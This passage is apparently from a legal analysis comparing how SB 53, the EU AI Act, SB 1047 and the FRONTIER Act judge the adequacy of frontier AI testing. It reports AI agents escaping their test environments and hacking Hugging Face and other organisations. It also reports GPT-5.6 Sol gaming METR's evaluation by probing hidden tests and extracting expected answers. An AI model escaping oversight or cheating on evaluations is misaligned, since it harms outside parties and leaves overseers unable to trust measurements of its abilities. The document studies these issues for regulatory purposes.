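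Small errors about a very large danger can be material too. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company's false denials of merger talks, the Supreme Court judged the importance of an uncertain event by both its probability and its size. On that approach, a change in the estimated chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in ten thousand could be material, while the same change in the chance of a minor fault would not be.

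### Who must prove that the statement was reasonable?

SB 53 has no rule on who must prove or disprove the exemption once the attorney general has shown that a statement was materially misleading. Its whistleblower provisions, by contrast, do assign a burden of proof. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Because legislators wrote a rule there, its absence here suggests that they left the question to the state's ordinary rules of evidence.

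Those rules probably put the burden on the developer. Under section 500 of California's Evidence Code, each side must prove the facts essential to its own claim or defence. In *Simpson Strong-Tie v. Gore* (2010), a case about a different statute, the state's Supreme Court applied the general principle that whoever claims an exemption must prove that it applies. The developer also holds the evidence, including the records of what its testers tried and what they told their managers.

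The clause on reasonable statements made in good faith reads more naturally as an exception for the developer to prove, though a judge could reasonably disagree. The enacted text provides that the ban "does not apply" to such statements, rather than amending a definition, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the change in one passage of its analysis as "exempting" them. But in another passage, the committee describes the clause as clarifying that a "materially false or misleading statement" does not include a reasonable one made in good faith. On that description, unreasonableness is part of the offence and the attorney general must prove it.

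The burden of proof would decide close cases, and many cases about AI testing will be close. Suppose two credible experts disagree about whether one attempt per question was enough, and the judge can't choose between them. The developer would lose the exemption if it had the burden, but would keep it and owe nothing if the attorney general had the burden.

### What counts as a reasonable basis?

American advertising law has the most developed answer. Since a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Under this rule, known as substantiation, a claim made without adequate evidence is unlawful, so the FTC need not prove that it is false. To decide how much evidence is adequate, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the consequences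 if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting better evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises a particular level of proof, such as by saying "tests show", must have at least that level.

In 2025 the FTC applied the rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose writing, little better than a coin toss. According to the agency, Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model only to classify academic writing but advertised the tool for much wider use. The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to keep that evidence. Workado settled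 without a trial, so no court tested the 53% figure.

As the FTC described it, Workado took a result that may have been sound under one set of conditions and claimed it held under all of them. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have a similar problem. A developer might give a model a single attempt, test it without tools, or test a version that still refuses dangerous requests, and then claim the result holds generally.

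Texas relied on its general consumer protection law in a 2024 case against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations" (outputs in which the AI invents something) below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, said his investigation had found the company's figures likely inaccurate, but he did not publish a measured rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure.

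If testers check n outputs and find no severe errors, the highest severe-error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 outputs, they would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find none. An enforcer can question a company's claim that rests on fewer checks without knowing the true error rate.

Both cases were easier than one under SB 53 would be. A person can compare a summary with the patient's record, and a tester who knows who wrote each text can score a detector's answers. Nobody can check a claim about biological weapons that way, so the argument would be about how well a proxy test reflects the real danger. Both companies settled, so neither case produced a ruling on how much testing an AI company needs to support a claim.

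The FTC's rule also goes further than SB 53. A developer whose claim is materially true and not misleading doesn't need the exemption, even if it did no testing. The attorney general would have to argue that an unqualified claim about a model's abilities implies that the developer had checked, so the lack of proper testing made the claim misleading in the way that *Omnicare* describes. California courts are also cautious about the substantiation rule. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a state appeals court held that the plaintiff in a private lawsuit had to prove a company's advertising claims false. The court noted, however, that state law lets prosecutors, including the attorney general, demand the evidence behind an advertising claim.

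### How a case about a sentence becomes a case about the tests

The exemption requires reasonableness as well as good faith, so a judge cannot easily apply it to a belief about a model's abilities without examining how the developer formed that belief. In the invented case, the judge would have to consider the same questions about the sample, the single attempt and the threshold as in an adequacy review. SB 53 gives no regulator the power to judge a developer's testing, but its exemption may lead a court to do so.

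Securities law has a close precedent for this. Directors and underwriters can escape liability under section 11 if they prove that, "after reasonable investigation", they had reasonable grounds to believe a statement and did believe it. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal judge rejected this defence from directors and underwriters of a company that built bowling alleys. They had mostly accepted the managers' answers without checking them against the company's documents. The judge decided whether each defendant had done enough, without setting general rules for investigating a company.

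A developer would point out that SB 53 lacks the words "after reasonable investigation". It could argue that honestly reporting what its tests found was reasonable, and that legislators who chose not to set testing standards cannot have meant judges to invent them case by case. Both sides could quote the act's findings, where the legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The attorney general could cite this as a measure of what is reasonable when the subject is a biological weapon. The developer could answer that, in the same sentence, the legislature named transparency as the act's aim and treated due care as left to the companies.

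The developer's argument is strongest for a claim limited to the test result. "The model scored 28%" can be reasonable if the developer ran the test and copied the number correctly. But that result may not support the claim "The model is below expert level," and it is hard to see how a judge could call that claim reasonable without considering the quality of the test. The extent of any review would therefore depend on the developer's wording. The table shows this for a developer that has only the 28% result when it publishes.

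| What the developer publishes | What the attorney general would have to show | How closely a court would examine the tests |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon" | That it can, or that the sentence implies much stronger evidence than a quiz | Very closely, including whether a quiz can support such a claim at all |
| "The model is below expert level" | That it probably isn't, or that the sentence hides how little testing lay behind it | Closely, including the sample, the number of attempts and the threshold |
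| "We believe the model is below expert level" | Facts about the testing that conflict with what readers would assume | To some extent, mainly to learn what the developer did and knew |
| "The model answered 14 of 50 questions correctly, with one attempt at each. Stronger methods might raise the score" | That the figures are wrong, or that other facts make them misleading | Hardly at all |
| Nothing about biology | A breach of the separate duty to publish a summary | Not at all under this ban |

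If the developer already knew of the 46% result, the cautious wording in the fourth row would become risky, because "stronger methods might raise the score" would present a known result as a mere possibility. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Alphabet* (2021), a case about a privacy flaw at Google, that a warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as something that only might happen.

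The exemption most naturally refers to the circumstances when the statement was made, so a better test a month later would not make an earlier claim unreasonable. It might help the attorney general to show that the developer could easily have run the better test at the start. SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a published claim that later evidence undermines, but a developer that repeated the claim after seeing the 46% result would be making a new statement under new circumstances.

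Even at its broadest, this review would be narrower than a regulator's. The judge would ask whether a developer could reasonably have made the claim on the evidence it had. More than one way of testing could meet that standard, and the judge would not decide whether the developer should have released the model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed promise

The first prominent allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 concerned its conduct more than its statements. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking a precautionary approach. OpenAI's safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

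Days later, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that these were not all the safeguards OpenAI had promised. According to a second article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods, and that it had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

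This is an allegation of a broken promise, so it falls mainly under the duty to comply with the framework. It would become a false-statement case only if OpenAI had also claimed to have followed its framework and that claim was materially false or misleading. The distinction matters because the good-faith exemption covers statements but not conduct. If a court adopted The Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI could not avoid liability for failing to comply by showing that its own reading was sincere and reasonable. It could still ask for a small penalty, since the amount depends on severity.

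Without the exemption, the framework's meaning matters even more. A court might hold ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. But judges tend to interpret penalty laws narrowly, and they might hesitate to punish a company for breaking a promise whose meaning was unclear. OpenAI's explanation also raises the question of whether the safety report clarified the framework's rule or changed it. If it made a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days.

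OpenAI's reading would also make the tests matter again, because the duty to add protections would depend on whether a model can act independently for long periods, and somebody has to measure that. As in a false-statement case, a court could then either accept the company's measurement or ask whether it was good enough. Much would depend on whether the framework promised protections for models that *have* this ability or only for models that OpenAI *finds* to have it. No public enforcement action seems to have followed the allegation.

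### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the caption of the complaint cites other laws. The case arose from an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The office says OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

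OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

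The allegations about strict control and constant oversight look like something SB 53 covers, because they concern how a developer manages dangerous models. The caption, however, cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the state's public nuisance law. The UCL bans "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, so a plaintiff could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support a UCL claim.

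An attorney general could plausibly prefer the older laws for several reasons. Under them, the state doesn't have to connect a statement to a risk that meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic. This could matter here because the state had concluded that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold does not limit the ban on false statements, but the parties would probably have disputed whether the risk was catastrophic. The UCL also has no good-faith exemption like SB 53's, and it lets a court order a company to change its practices.

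The size of the penalties may not be much of a reason to prefer SB 53 either. IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But courts can count a great many violations of the older law. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

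In its nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge would have to assess how OpenAI ran its tests, even if all the company's public statements were accurate. The judge would decide whether the tests were safe to run, not whether their results justified releasing a model. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. SB 53's penalty section does not provide for such orders.

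## How does a regulator judge whether testing was good enough?

In a false-statement case, a court examines a developer's tests only as far as it must to decide whether the developer's claims about them were false. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them to a standard set in the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can penalise a developer that falls short even if it described its testing accurately.

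The European Commission does this work mainly through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations, require corrective steps and seek fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

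### The duty to test

The strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares frontier AI laws and shows that the EU also counts more kinds of harm, including disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights.

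Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from attack.

The testing standard's two requirements, that protocols be standardised and that they be state of the art, are hard to meet together. A protocol becomes standardised when specialists settle on it, but the state of the art in AI testing changes every few months. A developer could follow a widely used protocol that researchers already know to be weak, or use a better method that nobody has standardised.

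The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is the nearest thing to a detailed written standard. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, while other developers must show compliance by alternative adequate means. The Code's safety chapter calls for evaluations rigorous enough for others to reproduce, and for elicitation that matches what the relevant attackers could achieve. It treats the state of the art as ahead of ordinary best practice, so a signatory cannot defend a weak test merely by showing that its competitors' tests are just as weak.

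### Asking for the file

The Commission's enforcement powers range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. The current wording is in the European Commission's *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, and *Article 101* on fines. Article 93 covers the measures the Commission can require.

Under Article 91, the Commission can formally request the technical documentation that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a bad answer. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer so that both sides can clarify what the documents mean.

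The office should receive some documents without asking, because the European Commission's guidelines tell developers to submit safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents through a secure platform. Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including a detailed description of how the developer evaluated the model, the metrics, the results, and how it looked for limitations in its methods. Signatories of the Code must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that a reviewer can see, for instance, whether the model failed at a task or refused to attempt it.

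Suppose the invented developer submits its file. The reviewer would have to start from the decision to release the model without stronger safeguards. A quiz about failed laboratory procedures covers only part of what an amateur would need to make a weapon. If the developer also ran tests on planning or obtaining materials, the quiz might be a reasonable part of the evidence. If the developer had only the quiz, the reviewer could reject its case for release without examining any statistics.

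Then there is the size of the test. The 28% score on 50 questions didn't rule out the specialists' 40%, and a reviewer could show that the test was always likely to fail in this way. To rule out 40% with 95% confidence, the model had to get 13 or fewer questions right. A model with a true success rate of exactly 28% would do so only about 45% of the time. For an 80% chance of ruling out the threshold, the developer needed roughly this many questions:

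n ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60) + 0.84 × √(0.28 × 0.72)) ÷ (0.40 − 0.28)]² ≈ 124

The 1.96 sets the confidence level and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of success. The calculation takes a minute, and doing it before testing would have shown the developer that 50 questions were too few. Reporting the result accurately would not fix that defect, so the defect is more clearly a matter for adequacy review than for a ban on false statements.

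The reviewer would also compare the developer's elicitation with what other developers do. OpenAI uses helpful-only models and maximum reasoning effort, so it would be hard to defend one attempt per question with no extra training as the state of the art, particularly if the people the developer worries about could spend months on the problem.

The developer also needs to justify the threshold. The reviewer would want to know how many specialists took the quiz, whether they could look things up, and why their average was the right point of comparison. An amateur might score 5% on the same questions, so a model that scores 35% could help that person a great deal while staying "below expert level". The developer might have a good answer, such as that partial help doesn't get amateurs far in a real laboratory, but it would have to produce evidence for it.

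Finally, the reviewer would ask for every run, including those left out of the report, and for the records of the release decision. If the 46% result existed when that decision was made, the records should show who saw it and why it did not change the plan. The Act sets no numerical pass mark for any of this. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the quiz, and a developer would be entitled to say so in its defence.

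### Testing the model again

If the Commission can't tell from the developer's answers whether the developer complied, Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of the model. The Office can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, without first finding the developer's answers insufficient. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf.

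The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can require access to source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be, and can make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Switching off the logging keeps the developer from learning the Commission's questions and preparing its next model for them.

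With this access, evaluators could give the invented model 200 fresh questions, allow ten attempts at each, and use a version that doesn't refuse. If they had the weights, they could also train it further on laboratory problems. This would give direct evidence of what the first test missed, and the developer could no longer argue that nobody knows whether stronger elicitation would have mattered.

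In May 2026, the Commission still depended on the companies' goodwill, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes. OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting as far as discussing access. Since August, a company that refuses access can be fined.

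### Required measures

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to require changes. It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives. It can request safeguards if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

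Article 55 is missing from that list of duties. On a literal reading, the Commission can fine a developer for weak testing, but the article doesn't expressly let it order a retest. To require safeguards, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a serious concern, so proof of a poor test would not be enough. The gap may matter little in practice, because a developer facing a fine for a continuing breach has a strong reason to repeat the test. During a structured dialogue, the developer can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, which the Commission can make binding.

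In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. This power comes from the procedural regulation. The Act's articles on requests, evaluations and fines do not mention it, so a company might contest whether the Commission could create it in that regulation.

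### Fines, including fines for bad answers

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be about 0.005% of that company's turnover.

The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus evidence, and give access to the file. It normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to ten years in total.

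The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. EU judges generally give the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a dispute over a merger between packaging companies, the Court held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it can support the conclusions. A Commission case against a developer's quiz would have to meet the same standard, so the Commission's own evaluation would need better statistics than the developer's.

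The Commission can also fine a developer for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. EU law therefore combines liability for misstatements with review of whether testing was adequate, and the two work well together. If the Commission asks the invented developer for every run of its biology tests and receives only the 28% result, it can fine the company for omitting the 46% result without deciding how good either test was. If the developer sends both results, it gives the Commission the strongest evidence that its original test was inadequate.

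The EU's version of misstatement liability covers incomplete answers, which SB 53's ban on false statements doesn't mention. It has no good-faith exemption, but the Commission must show intention or negligence, so an honest mistake should escape a fine unless the developer was careless. California draws a similar line, except that the developer there would probably have to prove that it was careful. The EU provision is narrower in that it covers only what a developer tells the Commission in reply to a request. It doesn't cover a misleading blog post, although the Commission could ask about the post.

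### "Simple" requests and requests by decision

EU competition law has long given the Commission two ways to ask a company for information. A company may decline to answer a simple request, but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission asks by formal decision, the company must answer and can be fined for an incomplete answer or for not answering, but it can challenge the decision in court.

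A legal analysis on Mondaq describes much the same division for certain finished AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. Article 91 does not make this division for the models themselves. It provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply.

This matters in practice because the AI Office headed its first requests to model developers "Simple request for information". Under the Act's wording, the recipients had to answer anyway. A company fined for ignoring a request could argue that the heading, read in light of older EU law, meant that answering was optional. The Commission could remove that argument by repeating the questions in a formal decision. The procedural regulation already provides for a decision when the Commission seeks access to a model.

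### What the Commission has done so far

The requests went out on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while the Mondaq analysis gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office, and 29 August was a Saturday. The public probably heard of the requests on 29 August, since Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote about the enforcement drive on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

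The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about the safety and security of models and about copyright. Mondaq attributes that number to the copyright requests alone, which went to developers that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It is not clear how many companies received the safety questions.

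The requests came after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October, Virkkunen confirmed that both had received requests, along with several Chinese companies, and warned of a clear danger that competition would push firms to release products they had not tested enough (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). By then the Commission was reviewing the replies and drawing on advice from the scientific panel's 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

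In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions come closer to testing whether a company's practices were good enough than a request for a copy of its policy would, because what a company changed gives some indication of what was wrong before.

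As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation, required measure or fine under these powers. It might have begun an evaluation without announcing it, since Article 92 does not require publicity. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to back the full range of steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

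EU investigations often take years, so four months is a short time. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the rules.

### Judging the tests after harm

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a different kind of adequacy review. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The factors for a court to consider in judging that care included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how that protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and evaluated the risk.

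The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could therefore have judged a developer's testing, but usually after something had gone wrong or nearly had. (New York's dropped ban on releasing a model at unreasonable risk would have let a court act without waiting for harm.)

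If the invented model had helped someone make a weapon, a judge would have evidence of what kind of help it gave, which no reviewer can obtain in advance. But hindsight would also make the earlier warnings look more obvious than they were. The developer would argue that a reasonable test could have missed this use, and that better testing would not have changed the outcome. The state would have to answer both arguments with expert witnesses, perhaps years after the developer had retired the model.

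Courts have ruled on whether an industry's usual practice is good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court case, tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt precautions that are plainly worth having. A judge following that approach would not accept one attempt per question merely because other developers also tested that way.

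An agency has the advantage over a court when a bad test does no harm, which is presumably most of the time. It can compare files from several developers and ask follow-up questions, and it doesn't have to trace an injury to a particular test. But the Commission both investigates and decides each case, at least until a company appeals. Much of its work is also confidential dialogue, so other developers may learn little about what it considers adequate, whereas a court's reasoning would usually be public. A developer that expected to pay for any disaster might also test more than an agency would know to ask for. How much more is uncertain, since a catastrophe on the scale these laws cover could cost more than the company is worth.

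### The FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bring a form of adequacy review to the United States. The July 2026 text would require the biggest developers of frontier models to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement covers those that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

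The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. This includes testing, because the framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds and assesses models against them. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and to Commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response is enough.

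Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. To apply this standard to the invented developer, a verifier would need to estimate the risk, and a 50-question quiz would be a poor basis for that estimate. But the verifier could also approve a model after weak testing if it thought the benefits were large enough, which a reviewer applying Article 55 of the EU Act could not properly do.

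Commerce would mostly judge the verifiers. Its new Under Secretary for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and could license a verifier only after finding its proposed benchmarks and methods adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. To enforce that rule, the department would have to judge the models themselves. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.

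In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could judge a model directly and, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The Secretary would have to explain the finding in writing and, if the department had published relevant methods, apply them in a technical assessment. A federal body could therefore judge the testing to a limited extent, because Commerce would have final authority over a verifier's methods and, when the risk is imminent, over the model itself.

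Below that level of danger, a verifier's poor opinion would have limited effect. The section on verification penalises a developer that fails to hire a verifier, denies it access or doesn't respond to its report, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, but does not list rejecting a recommendation as a violation. The developer must publish a redacted copy of each report, which would add some pressure.

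| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the testing | The Commission or its appointed experts, subject to appeal | A court | A licensed private verifier, with Commerce acting in emergencies |
| When | At any time while the rules apply | Mainly after harm or an imminent threat | At least every six months |
| Standard | State-of-the-art evaluation | Reasonable care | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
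| What can follow | Fines, safeguards, withdrawal of the model | Penalties based on training cost, court orders | Public report, fines for not cooperating, emergency suspension |

The bill also bans false statements, but its ban is weaker than California's. It covers only the transparency report that accompanies a model, and only statements that a developer knows are inaccurate or give a false impression. It repeats the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, though a developer that knew its report was misleading would rarely qualify. The federal attorney general could enforce the ban, as could state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports under the act, and a court could order a developer to comply.

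## What gets past a rule against false statements?

A ban on false statements and a review of the testing can reach opposite results on the same facts. In the invented 50-question test, for example, the model answered 28% of the questions correctly with one attempt at each and 46% in a run with stronger elicitation. The developer's threshold, the specialists' average of 40%, lies between the two scores.

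The table below compares what each law covers in five variants of that case, assuming the enforcer already has the full file. It therefore does not compare how likely anyone is to find out. The SB 53 column includes the framework compliance duty as well as the ban.

| Variant | What the developer does | Does SB 53 catch it? | Does the EU AI Act catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | Publishes 28% without running the test | Yes. The statement is false, and nobody could make it in good faith | Yes. There was no evaluation, and repeating the score to the Commission would be a further breach |
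| Bad result left out | Has both results, publishes only the 28% and claims "below expert level" | Yes. The missing result makes the claim misleading. Silence about biology might escape | Yes. The Commission can ask for every run and fine an incomplete answer |
| Weak elicitation, honestly described | Publishes "14 of 50 correct, one attempt at each" and releases the model without stronger safeguards | No, unless its framework promised a stronger test | Yes, if one attempt falls short of the state of the art |
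| Framework that promises little | Promises to "consider" biology tests "as appropriate", runs none and makes no claim about biology | Probably not. It kept its promise and said nothing false | Yes. The duty to test does not depend on the framework |
| Sound test, wrongly summarised | Asks 200 questions after extra training, gets 104 correct answers (52%) and adds stronger safeguards, but publishes "below expert level" | Yes, unless the mistake was reasonable and in good faith | Mostly not. The testing was sound, and the fine for misleading information covers only replies to the Commission |

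California's law does better only in the case of the wrongly summarised test. The error bar around 52% on 200 questions runs from about 45% to 59%, so the published sentence is wrong on any reading of the data. The developer might argue that the error was not material because it had added the safeguards anyway, but a business customer allowed to use the model without some of its filters would probably disagree.

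SB 53 misses the honest weak test and the thin framework, where the developer never looked hard for the dangerous ability. A developer that runs the stronger test and gets 46% can no longer safely publish "below expert level" and may have to report the result, whereas one that never runs it can truthfully publish its 28% from the weaker test if it words the claim carefully. Taken alone, the ban on false statements therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against the stronger test. The EU rule removes that reason because failing to look for the ability is itself the breach.

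### A true figure that settles little

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles long software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model succeeds on half of the time. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

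Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had evaluated with the same test software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it counted those attempts.

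| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each way of handling an attempt in which the model cheated has a defect. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the problem honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

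Suppose a developer's framework promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week. This rule would not require the safeguards under METR's standard method, but it would under either of the others. The developer could accurately publish the sentence "an independent evaluator put the time horizon at 11.3 hours". If it left out METR's doubts, an attorney general could call the sentence a half-truth. If it included them in the next line, a ban on false statements would have little to prohibit, and a duty to comply with the framework would help only if the framework had specified in advance how to score cheating.

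An EU reviewer could do more about this developer by refusing to accept 11.3 hours as a reason for skipping the safeguards. The reviewer could also ask for tasks that are harder to cheat on, or for instructions that forbid cheating more clearly, since METR believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. But the reviewer would not know the right number either, because METR could not produce one even with access to the final model, a version it calls "railfree" and the model's raw reasoning.

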